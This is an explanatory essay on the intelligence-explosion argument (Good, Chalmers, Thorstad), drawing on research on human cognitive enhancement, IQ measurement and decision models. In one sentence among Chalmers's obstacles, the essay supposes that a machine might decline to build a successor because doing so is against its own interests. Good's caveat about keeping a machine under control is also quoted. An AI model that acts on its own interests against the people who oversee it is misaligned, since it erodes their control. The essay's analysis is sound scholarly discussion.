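# Can intelligence be improved repeatedly? The argument, and the biological and physical limits on enhancing human thought

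## What it means to improve intelligence, once or repeatedly

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an intelligent system makes a more intelligent one, which does the same in turn, until the result is far more intelligent than any human. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine would design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He concluded that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations omit this condition, though Vinge (1993) keeps it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.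 Good also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

The argument for repeated improvement needs a reason to think that a machine better than people at design could design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the first machine, then it is one of the machines that people are able to design. A better designer than people can go beyond the best that people are able to design, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the next machine. How large each improvement would be remains open, and Chalmers's formal version of the argument depends on it.

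The reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Chalmers points out that an enhanced person might find further enhancements that the rest of us would miss. Humans are an obvious test case because they are already intelligent and many of them very much want to be more so, yet their intelligence has not shown runaway growth.

That may mean that brains, and intelligence in general, are very hard to improve, in which case the human record counts against Good's argument. Or perhaps people have simply lacked access to their own brains. Nobody can change a part of their brain in the morning and test the result by the afternoon, whereas a program can in principle be changed and tested that way. Chalmers leans towards the second explanation. He calls enhancement that keeps a biological core "at best a first stage", because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may impose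 limits of its own. He also notes that having a baby, the standard way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously an extendible method, his term for a method that can easily be improved to get more intelligent results.

### General ability and the IQ scale

Intelligence here means the ability to solve a wide range of new problems. This excludes a pocket calculator, which solves only a narrow range, and reciting memorised answers, which doesn't require solving anything new. Psychologists estimate this ability in people by combining scores from many mental tests into one, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in 1904, when he found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed unrelated. From such correlations, a statistical procedure extracts a general factor, g, which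 typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test.

What g represents is disputed. Psychologists know little about what causes the correlations, and Chalmers mentions an argument by Shalizi that g is a statistical artefact. Whoever is right, g is derived from differences among living people, so it does not reflect features that every brain shares. It therefore can't be used to predict whether changing such a feature would improve all abilities together or only one. Chalmers makes a similar point about machines, that abilities that go together in humans need not go together in other systems.

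The IQ scale adds a complication because it scores people relative to others their age. Test developers give the test to a large sample, rank the raw scores within each age group, and assign each rank the value it would have on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The number of right answers affects the IQ score only through this ranking. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* applies this method to 24 million simulated people who take a 31-item test. A score of 100 is the middle of the age group, 115 is higher than about 84 percent of it, and 130 is higher than about 98 percent. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for test developers by Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025), uses the term "norm-referenced" for scores like these, which express a person's performance in relation to a reference population.

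If every child in a country doubled their number of right answers overnight, the average IQ at the next norming would still be 100. Measured against a fixed standard, scores did rise by around three points a decade through much of the twentieth century, but each new edition of a test reset the average to 100.

Differences between IQ scores are also hard to interpret. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, compare IQ with length. The difference between 65 and 80 centimetres is the same length as the difference between 100 and 115. Nobody can show the same for IQ, because a standard deviation measures how much a group varies, not an amount of ability. Beaujean and colleagues conclude that IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they only rank people. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* takes the same view of psychometric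 data, and therefore transforms children's scores with a formula that preserves their order but changes the gaps between them.

Calling one person "twice as intelligent" as another has no meaning on an IQ scale, because the ratio between two people's scores depends on which scale is used. Two people who are one and two standard deviations above average have IQs of 115 and 130, so the second score is 13 percent higher. Many subtests use a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, on which the same people score 13 and 16, a difference of 23 percent. In standard deviations above the average, they score 1 and 2, so the second score is double the first.

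Some quantities can double, such as the number of digits a person can repeat back or the number of problems they solve in an hour, and claims about compounding gains are safer in units like these. The choice of measure still matters. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

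### Repair, skill, ability and recursion

"Improving intelligence" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

The best-supported gains come from repairing a deficit. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and the brain needs those hormones to develop and work normally. *Iodine supplementation improves cognition in mildly iodine-deficient children* (Gordon et al., 2009) describes a trial in which 184 children in Dunedin, New Zealand, took a daily tablet of iodine or placebo for 28 weeks. The iodine group ended 0.19 standard deviations ahead on the overall cognitive score, which is about 3 IQ points. The gain came from two of the four tests, both of them reasoning tests. *Iodine supplementation improves cognition in iodine-deficient schoolchildren in Albania* (Zimmermann et al., 2006) reports gains on four of seven tests in a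 trial of 310 children with a worse deficiency, 87 percent of whom had goitre, a swollen thyroid.

Severe deficiency that begins before birth has a much larger effect. *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine* describes a meta-analysis of 37 Chinese studies in which children from communities with enough iodine scored about 12 points higher than children from severely deficient areas who received no supplements. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the communities differed in more than their iodine. But the gap was only about 5 points for children in deficient areas who had received iodine both before and after birth, as one would expect if iodine caused much of the difference. Young, Gaylor and colleagues (2026), in *Diet and the Developing Brain*, cite an estimate that ending iron, zinc and iodine deficiencies could add 10 points to the world's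 mean IQ. That would be an enormous public good, but the gain could not be repeated, because correcting a deficiency restores at most what the deficiency took away.

Learning a skill can produce much larger gains. A long-distance runner known as S.F. practised repeating back strings of digits for two years and went from seven digits to 79. He recoded the digits as running times, many of which he already knew. When the experimenters switched to letters, he was back at seven. Norris and colleagues, in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, review several such cases and find little evidence that even extensive practice changes the underlying capacity. The learners had found a way to use long-term memory for the task.

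Raising general ability means getting better at many kinds of problems one has not practised. The clearest example is growing up. A ten-year-old can solve a wide range of problems that the same child could not solve at five, including kinds that nobody taught them. The average child's IQ is 100 at both ages because the norms compare children only with others of their age. Researchers who test cognitive enhancement in healthy adults are looking for a small fraction of this effect.

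None of these examples is recursive. The children in Dunedin reasoned a little better, but this did not make the next tablet more effective. Recalling 79 digits did not help S.F. invent a better memory technique, and a growing child does not plan the next stage of its own brain development. For improvement to be recursive, the gain has to improve the abilities that produced it. A pharmacologist's improvement would be recursive if she discovered a drug that made her better at pharmacology, used that improved ability to find a second drug she would otherwise have missed, then took that one and continued her research. Chalmers calls a capacity self-amplifying if increases in it bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it.

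The pharmacologist might raise her ability once and then get no further, for either of two ordinary reasons. The first drug might improve her concentration when her problem was a lack of ideas. Or the second drug might be so much harder to find than the first that her extra ability isn't enough to find it.

### Faster thinking, better thinking, and the size of a gain

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so in his terms a system that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. A mouse whose brain ran a thousand times faster would make the same decisions sooner. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument for a speed explosion, in which faster processors make for faster designers, who then produce the next processor sooner. In principle, a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, though Chalmers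 thinks the two ideas work particularly well together.

Tests on people tend to blur the distinction because many of them are timed. Three of the four tests on which the Albanian children improved with iodine reward speed (marking targets, searching for symbols and naming objects), and only the fourth, a set of visual puzzles, is mainly about reasoning. The Dunedin results were nearly the reverse, with improvement in matrix reasoning but not in symbol search. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the two groups were not equally deficient and took different sets of tests.

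In this report, a small improvement is a gain within the range over which people already differ. Going from IQ 100 to 145 is therefore small, however much it would change a person's life. A large improvement takes a mind well beyond the most capable human. Chalmers sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which must be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

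Some people have an IQ of 145, so a human brain can evidently work that well, and the open question about small improvements is how to get a given brain to that level. No living person shows that large improvements are possible, and IQ can't measure them because it scores people by rank. If all eight billion living people were ranked in a single list, the top person would score about 195 and there would be no higher rank to assign, so "an IQ of 1,000" is meaningless for a machine or an enhanced human. Real norming samples are far smaller, and psychologists already doubt reported scores much above 160.

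### How to read a trial: effect size and transfer

Researchers usually report the result of an enhancement trial as an effect size, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect size of 0.2 on a broad test of ability equals 3 IQ points. With an effect of that size, the average treated person would score higher than about 58 percent of the untreated group, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect. Nobody would notice the difference in conversation, but it could matter across a whole country. The conversion to IQ points makes sense only for a broad test, so an effect of 0.2 on one memory task doesn't show that IQ rose by 3 points.

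The size of a measured improvement depends on what it is compared with. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, people who had trained their working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds) improved on a test of digit span with an effect size of 0.69. That looks large next to the iodine result because it compares the trained group with itself before the training. The group's average rose by half a digit, from 8.11 to 8.61, but the untrained control group also improved, from 7.72 to 8.07. The trained group therefore gained 0.15 of a digit more than the control group, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

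The same experiment illustrates transfer, which is improvement on tasks that a person has not practised. Transfer distinguishes a rise in general ability from a new skill, and a gain is stronger evidence of such a rise when the test differs more from the training. Digit span closely resembles working-memory exercises. The training did not improve reasoning by analogy, which resembles them less. Even a gain on unpractised tasks can be misleading if the comparison group did nothing in the meantime. Norris and colleagues describe an experiment by Harrison and others in which people who had practised simple memory-span tasks got better at recalling words and the positions of arrows, which they had not practised. People who had spent their sessions on visual search improved just as much.

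## The argument that the parts of intelligence can be improved

One argument that people could become more intelligent starts with the parts of thinking. Someone solving a new problem has to remember what they have already worked out, keep several things in mind at once, and make many small decisions quickly and correctly. Psychologists can measure these abilities separately, so each counts as a component of intelligence. The argument has three premises:

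1. Solving new problems depends on components like these.
2. In a given person, each component could be better than it is.
3. If one component improves and the others stay the same, the person gets better at solving problems.

If the premises are true, at least a small improvement is possible for that person. How to achieve it and whether a second improvement would follow are separate questions.

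Few people dispute that thinking has components. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2002) describes intelligence as a collection of interdependent subsystems and compares them to organs. A person needs a heart to chase prey, even though the heart does not do the chasing. But if the components depend on one another this closely, it may be hard to improve one without changing the others.

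### Memory slips in long chains of reasoning

Suppose someone is working through an argument in their head, and at each step they have a 1 percent chance of losing or misremembering something they need. If a single slip ruins the result, their chance of getting through n steps is 0.99^n, which is about 90 percent for ten steps and 50 percent for 69. If the chance of a slip were 0.1 percent, they could go about 693 steps before their chance of success fell to 50 percent. The number of steps a person has an even chance of finishing is about 0.69 divided by their error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that number about ten times as large.

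Most of this gain would not show up on a short test. The person with the better memory solves 99 percent of ten-step problems instead of 90 percent, but 74 percent of 300-step problems instead of 5 percent.

These error rates are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that slips are independent and that nobody catches them. In practice, people check their work. Someone who slips on 1 percent of steps but catches nine out of ten slips has a final error rate of 0.1 percent, the same as the person with the better memory. Writing things down also reduces errors. A more reliable memory therefore helps most with problems that people have to solve in their heads.

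People differ in how well they keep track of their own work. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a study by McPherson and Renwick of children learning musical instruments. Some children made far fewer errors the second time they played a piece, which the researchers put down to an outstanding ability to remember the first attempt and learn from its mistakes. Slower learners either didn't notice their mistakes or had forgotten them by the time they played the piece again.

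### Working memory

Working memory limits how many things a person can consider at once. Sotala reviews research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people imagining how a situation will unfold usually handle about three causes and six changes of state. Klein suspects that working memory sets this limit.

In one example, a professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor considered inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and got much of the outcome right. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and did not work through what would happen. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. Including the government's caution as a fourth cause might have corrected the forecast, but it would have doubled the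 number of pairs of causes that could affect each other, from three to six. Holding one more item in mind can therefore help a lot, but the work of using the items grows faster than their number. The example is weak evidence about working memory, since the professor may have known more economics.

Better evidence comes from comparing people. Those with larger working memories tend to learn faster, and child prodigies tend to have exceptional working memories as well as high IQs. It is less clear what a larger working memory consists of. Sotala points out that it is not like a computer's memory chips, which an engineer can simply add to. One hypothesis is that people with larger working memories are better at separating relevant from irrelevant information. They might then have no more room than anyone else, but fill less of it with things they don't need.

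### Decision speed and accuracy

People can make faster decisions by being careless, so a gain in speed alone does not show that a person has become better at deciding. The drift-diffusion model, a standard mathematical model of choices between two options, can distinguish better decision-making from carelessness.

In the model, a person judging whether a screen shows more or fewer than 50 asterisks keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. The total moves up or down at random, but on average it moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, called the drift. The person answers when the total reaches one of two bounds, +a for the correct answer or −a for the wrong one. Because the movement is partly random, the total sometimes reaches the wrong bound first.

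*Cognitive Models in Intelligence Research* explains that researchers usually fix the amount of noise at a standard value, such as 0.1 or 1, because the data cannot pin down every quantity in the model at once. With the noise set to 1, the results are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. The decision time leaves out the time taken to see the screen and press a key. The table applies the formulas to a few cases, with time in seconds.

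| Drift (v) | Bound (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 |

A person with a drift of 1 who lowers their bound from 1 to 0.5 decides in less than a third of the time, but their error rate rises from 12 to 27 percent. If they raise the bound to 2 instead, they make few errors but take more than twice as long. Doubling the drift makes them both faster and more accurate. If they also halve the bound from 1 to 0.5, they are as accurate as they were originally and decide in a quarter of the time.

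Older people can be slower without making worse decisions. In *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence*, older participants were slower largely because they were more cautious, generally setting wider bounds, and took longer to see and respond. Age had no significant overall relation to drift, the rate at which people gather evidence for a decision, although the results varied from task to task.

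Psychologists have often misleadingly called drift "processing speed". *The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same decisions with a second model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the first answer to reach its threshold wins. This model separates two things that drift combines. Speed is the average rate at which evidence builds up for both answers, and efficiency is how much faster it builds up for the correct one. Drift correlated at 0.59 to 0.89 with efficiency, but only 0.14 to 0.35 with speed.

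Weigard and colleagues then compared both measures with scores on a broad set of cognitive tests in about 1,000 young adults and 9,000 children aged nine and ten. In a task where people had to say whether each picture matched the one shown two pictures earlier, efficiency accounted for about 20 percent of the differences in overall test score among both adults and children, while speed accounted for less than 1 percent. That task also relies heavily on working memory, which probably explains part of the result. In an easier version, where people only had to recognise a fixed target, efficiency accounted for 5 percent of the differences among adults and 15 percent among children.

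Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, writes that at least some of the difference in IQ between people is simply a difference in speed. The results of Weigard and colleagues give this little support if speed means how fast evidence of any kind builds up. In their results, how well people picked out the relevant evidence mattered instead, and this is also one of the suggested explanations for differences in working memory. Speed and working memory may therefore be partly the same ability. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* also suggests this, because a common factor drawn from drift rates on five tasks correlated significantly with every other ability factor in the study.

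### The ablest people

For most people, the best evidence that a part of their intelligence could be better is that the same part is better in someone else. A person who loses track after 69 steps has the same kind of brain as someone who can manage far more. Hall applies this reasoning to intelligence as a whole, arguing that since people with IQs of up to 200 or so can exist, such levels of intelligence are possible. IQ scores are ranks, and nobody could establish one as high as 200, but the argument works just as well with 145.

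Hall also mentions people such as Leibniz and von Neumann, who seem to have had no trouble with any field, while many others get stuck in mathematics, economics or music. A few famous polymaths are a hand-picked sample, but they are evidence that great ability in one field need not reduce ability in others.

Extra ability also seems to remain useful near the top of the human range. Sotala cites results from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people in the United States. Within the top 1 percent of ability, 0.4 percent of the lowest quarter had tenure at one of the country's top 50 universities, compared with 3 percent of the highest quarter. About 1 percent of the general population has a patent, compared with 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter, 7.5 percent of the highest quarter, and 19 percent of a group selected as the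 top 1 in 10,000. Schooling, ambition and family background may explain some of these differences. But such large gaps within the top 1 percent would be surprising if ability stopped mattering above a certain level within the human range.

Comparisons between people can show only part of how intelligence might be improved, and Yudkowsky explains why with an example about eyes. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on an independent gene that only 20 percent of people had, just one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Any complex organ whose parts all need each other must therefore be nearly the same in everyone. This includes the brain, so the differences between people are mostly adjustments to shared machinery. Yudkowsky warns against paying these differences too much attention, since they are tiny compared with the difference between a human and an amoeba.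 They are good evidence that a typical person's components could be better, but they reveal little about what different machinery could do. They also can't show that the person who is already the best in the world at something could improve, because there is nobody better to compare that person with.

### When forgetting helps

A memory that kept everything would not necessarily be better. Someone who parks in a different place every day needs to remember today's place, and remembering the last 200 equally clearly would not help. Forgetting details can also make it easier to notice what many experiences have in common. Exceptional memory sometimes comes with difficulties, and human memory may have evolved as a compromise between keeping and discarding information.

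But the slips in the long chain of reasoning are not useful in this way, because the person still needs what they lost. A better memory would keep such things more reliably and still discard yesterday's parking place. The objection does change what the improvement would have to do. It might be fairly simple to make every memory last longer, for instance with a drug that strengthens storage, but it is much harder to do this for the right memories alone.

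### Correlation with general ability

People with efficient decision-making and large working memories tend to have higher general ability, or g. This correlation does not show that raising either component would raise g. Good health in childhood might improve all of them separately, or the tests might overlap because they all require concentration. Research on ageing faces the same problem. *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed on the Association between Age Differences* examines whether changes in mental speed cause cognitive ageing or only indicate it.

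Even if the whole correlation were causal, the gain would be moderate. When efficiency accounts for 20 percent of the differences in overall score, the correlation is about 0.45. Raising a person's efficiency by one standard deviation would then raise their score by 0.45 standard deviations, or about 7 IQ points. The true effect could be much smaller, since training in the working-memory experiment described earlier improved digit span slightly but did not improve reasoning by analogy.

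This objection does not apply to the memory calculation, which does not use a correlation. If a problem takes 300 steps and one slip ruins the attempt, making fewer slips means solving more problems. But the calculation cannot show how many problems are like that. The component argument is therefore strong for particular kinds of problem and weaker for general ability. Only experiments that change a component and then test people on unpractised tasks can show whether general ability improves.

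### The slowest part

Improving one component may also achieve little if another holds everything up. Suppose a chemist's project takes ten hours, of which nine are thinking and one is waiting for a reaction to finish. If she could do all the thinking instantly, the project would still take an hour, so she would work at most ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

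1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. For the chemist, thinking twice as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, thinking ten times as fast makes it 5.3 times as fast, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. Most of the possible gain comes early.

Errors limit improvement in a similar way. The calculation about memory assumed that memory slips were the only kind of mistake. If the person also makes a reasoning mistake on 1 percent of steps, they start with an even chance of finishing only about 34 steps. Reducing memory slips from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises that to about 63 steps, less than double, and even a perfect memory would raise it only to 69.

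A small improvement is still possible. The chemist gains something unless she could have done all her thinking while she waited. But the improvement in one component is not enough to work out how much a person's thinking will improve, because that also depends on what else is slow or unreliable.

### An unpredictable world

The last objection is that even if people could think better, it would not do them much good. Sotala discusses a version of it from Anderson and Lawrence, two critics of the idea that AI could become vastly more capable than people. They argue that past a certain point, large increases in intelligence would bring only small increases in foresight, because the further ahead someone predicts, the more possibilities they have to consider and the more their initial errors grow. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, halving the initial errors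 extends the useful forecast by only two days, and extending it by another two requires halving them again.

Some things do seem close to unpredictable. Sotala cites Kahneman and Klein, who conclude that nobody can develop reliable intuitions about the future price of individual shares or about political events in the long term. Geopolitical forecasts are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead, but those for three to five years ahead are little better than chance.

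Sotala accepts that these limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. He cites the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their many forecasts, so Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than everyone else. Part of their success came from technique, such as listing the ways an event could happen and investigating each one, so the contest does not isolate the value of intelligence. It does show that ordinary forecasters had plenty of room to improve.

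How predictable something is also depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere. Often it is enough to respond well to events after they happen. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee surprises like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they can answer questions about what governments will do next. A good poker player cannot predict the next card, but still wins more than a bad one over a thousand hands.

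The objection also has little force for problems that involve no forecasting. For example, a more reliable memory helps someone checking a 300-step proof. Designing a better mind probably involves both kinds of problem, since some of the work is reasoning and some is finding out how a complicated system responds to a change.

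## From a small improvement to a large one

A small improvement in intelligence leads to a large one only if more improvements follow it and they do not shrink too quickly. Chalmers argues that in machines they would follow. He divides the argument into three premises, so that critics have to say which one they reject:

1. People will build a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Once they have, a machine more intelligent than every human will soon exist.
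3. Once that machine exists, machines far more intelligent than every human will soon exist too.

He calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. By "soon" he means within decades, though he allows centuries for the equivalence premise to come true. In all three, he assumes that nothing stops those who can build such machines from building them. The equivalence premise is only about reaching the human level, while the other two are about improvement, and similar questions arise about improving people.

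### Getting past the human level

Chalmers supports the extension premise by considering how people would build the first human-level machine. If their method was extendible, they would soon improve it and get a machine above the human level. He expects programming to be extendible, because programmers can improve almost any program in some way. He expects the same of machine learning, because people can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer.

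Reproduction is not obviously extendible, because getting better at having babies does not make the babies more intelligent. Genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation, which simulates a particular brain in detail on a computer, improves by becoming more faithful to the original, so even a perfect emulation of an average person would be only as intelligent as that person. Chalmers expects emulation to help indirectly, since researchers could run emulated brains faster, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works.

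The AI researcher Drew McDermott objects that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answers in a 2012 reply to his critics that the extension premise needs only a small extension, from the human level to slightly above it. He expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods after that.

Someone could reject the extension premise by arguing that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be, that there is no easy way to improve on minds like ours, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at exactly our own level. Chalmers finds these claims implausible but does not rule them out. Differences in intelligence between people don't settle the matter, because they show only that most people could be more like the most intelligent.

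### A chain of better designers

To argue for the amplification premise, Chalmers starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than its designers. He calls its lead δ (delta), and counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another only if it leads by at least δ. He then claims that if one designer is significantly more intelligent than another, it can build something significantly more intelligent than anything the other could build. Since people could build the first machine, the first machine can build a second that leads it by at least δ, the second can build a third, and so on, until the steps add up to superintelligence.

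The claim about designers is a form of the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

McDermott points out that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, if each is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers replies that his definition excludes such a series, because every step has to be at least δ. He is right, but a definition can't ensure that anyone can take the next step. So McDermott's point is best understood as a doubt about the proportionality thesis.

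The size of the steps greatly affects how many rounds it takes to reach superintelligence. Suppose the human designers score 1 on some suitable measure, and superintelligence starts at 100, the multiple Chalmers uses as an example. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the score after n rounds is 1.1^n, which passes 100 in round 49. If each round instead adds a fixed 0.1, reaching 100 takes 990 rounds.

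Now suppose each gain is half the one before: 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The score is then 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never gets above 1.214. Every machine is more intelligent than the last, but none scores more than about 21 percent above the starting point. The table adds two cases in which the gains shrink more slowly.

| Each gain compared with the one before | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 49 rounds | Limit |
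|---|---|---|---|
| The same size | 2.6 | 107 | None |
| 2 percent smaller | 2.4 | 21 | 132 |
| 5 percent smaller | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Half the size | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The proportionality thesis therefore does not have to hold exactly. If each gain is 2 percent smaller than the one before, the score still passes 100, though not until round 144, but if each gain is 5 percent smaller, the score never gets past about seven. The two cases look almost the same after ten rounds, so a short record of improvement would be poor evidence about where the process ends. Chalmers also notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system and a limited number of rounds, such as 100.

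### The choice of measure

All of these figures depend on how intelligence is measured. The AI researcher Walsh, whose objections the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises, argues that fast growth can look ordinary on a logarithmic scale, and Chalmers concedes the same problem.

For example, we can rescore the 49 machines that each improve by 10 percent on a logarithmic scale, where the human designers get 1 and every tenfold increase in the original score adds 1. Each round then adds about 0.04, taking the score from 1 to about 3 over the whole series. The gain falls from 4.1 percent in the first round to 1.4 percent in the last, so the proportionality thesis is false on this scale, although it was true of the same machines on the original one.

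Rescaling doesn't change what the machines can do. If the last one can cure diseases that no human could cure, it doesn't matter much whether its score is 107 or 3. But because the scale can be changed, "each machine will be 10 percent better" is an empty claim until someone explains what 10 percent better means in practice.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. It uses a self-amplifying capacity, G, and a capacity that people care about, H.

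If G is programming ability, G(x) is the ability of a system x, and G′(x) is that of the best programmer x can create. G is self-amplifying if people can create a better programmer than themselves, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in each system that follows. In that case, if people score 1 and create a machine that scores 1.1, that machine can create one that scores at least 1.21. The next can score at least 1.33.

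Better programming ability (G) matters most if it brings some other ability with it, such as the ability to do science (H). Chalmers's argument requires only that a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H, so H can grow more slowly than G. For example, if G grows 10 percent a round and must increase a thousandfold to raise H a hundredfold, that increase in H takes 73 rounds, compared with 49 if H grew as fast as G.

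The two capacities don't have to occur in the same system. For example, a brilliant designer might be good at designing happy systems without being happy itself.

### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three kinds. A structural obstacle means that no useful capacity amplifies itself, because we are close to an upper limit, people can't create anything better than themselves, or returns diminish. A correlation obstacle means that G grows but the abilities people care about don't. A manifestation obstacle means that someone could build the next system but doesn't.

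Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most serious structural obstacle. Gradual improvement might also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. He thinks this is less likely because minds can vary in so many ways that some change will probably help. A designer can also jump straight to a distant design that looks promising.

But he considers manifestation obstacles more serious overall. A war or a shortage of energy could interrupt the work, or governments could forbid it. A machine might also be intelligent enough to see that creating a more intelligent successor is against its own interests. These possibilities are compatible with the proportionality thesis, because a designer can have an ability without using it.

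Enhanced people might well become more intelligent than anyone alive today, which would satisfy the extension premise. But if they kept a biological brain, they would face structural obstacles early, so Chalmers expects such enhancement to be only a first stage.

A teacher in the audience at one of his talks suggested a version of Good's argument that is entirely about people. As Chalmers retells it, a "superteacher" is better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

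Schools have trained teachers for a long time without causing such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that ordinary training may not extend far enough to produce a superteacher, in which case the extension premise fails. The proportionality thesis may also fail, because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily make pupils 10 percent better at teaching. Pupils' brains limit what they can learn, even from an excellent teacher. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish that an explosion will happen. Good's argument also needs support for the claim that designing machines differs from training teachers in the ways that matter.

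The economist Robin Hanson objects, conversely, that the conclusion is too weak to be interesting. He thinks rising test scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years. That might take people past today's most intelligent human, but not by as much as humans surpass mice. IQ points have no clear meaning at that level, but Hanson's sources of growth would still take far longer than the decades that the amplification premise allows.

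### Is the proportionality thesis true?

Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He expects that a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related abilities would lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10 percent in the next generation. As an example, he says the computing pioneer Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, but it enabled him to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

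In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes two main objections to this example. One is that it comes from a single, very favourable moment, early in a field's development, when easy discoveries are still available. Growth at one time is poor evidence of growth later. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026 if this kind of growth continued. It is now about eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at around 11 billion.

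Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. If the example is about design ability alone, the machines would need design ability too, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines had any. Nor is it obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, given that he designed a computer.

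These objections defeat the example, which leaves the thesis with little support but does not show that it is false. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument for it. He says he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 articles in a journal symposium on his paper focused on the thesis, because he thinks the argument may largely depend on it.

### Five reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours. He is willing to assume that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level.

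He first argues that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. This objection concerns how much evidence is enough, not whether any particular premise is false. It has more force against the claim that gains keep getting larger than against the less extraordinary claim that they are 10 percent in each of 49 rounds.

The next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that each catch takes longer than the last. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for it with far more people and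 money.

This bears on the proportionality thesis but does not settle it. Each step is harder than the last, but in a recursive process each designer is also more able, so the result depends on whether difficulty or ability grows faster. The chip industry hired its extra researchers from outside. If the extra research had had to come from better chips instead, the chips would have had to make researchers eighteen times as productive over those 43 years. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. An eighteenfold gain would have been easy if research ability had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, and much harder if each doubling had helped only a little.

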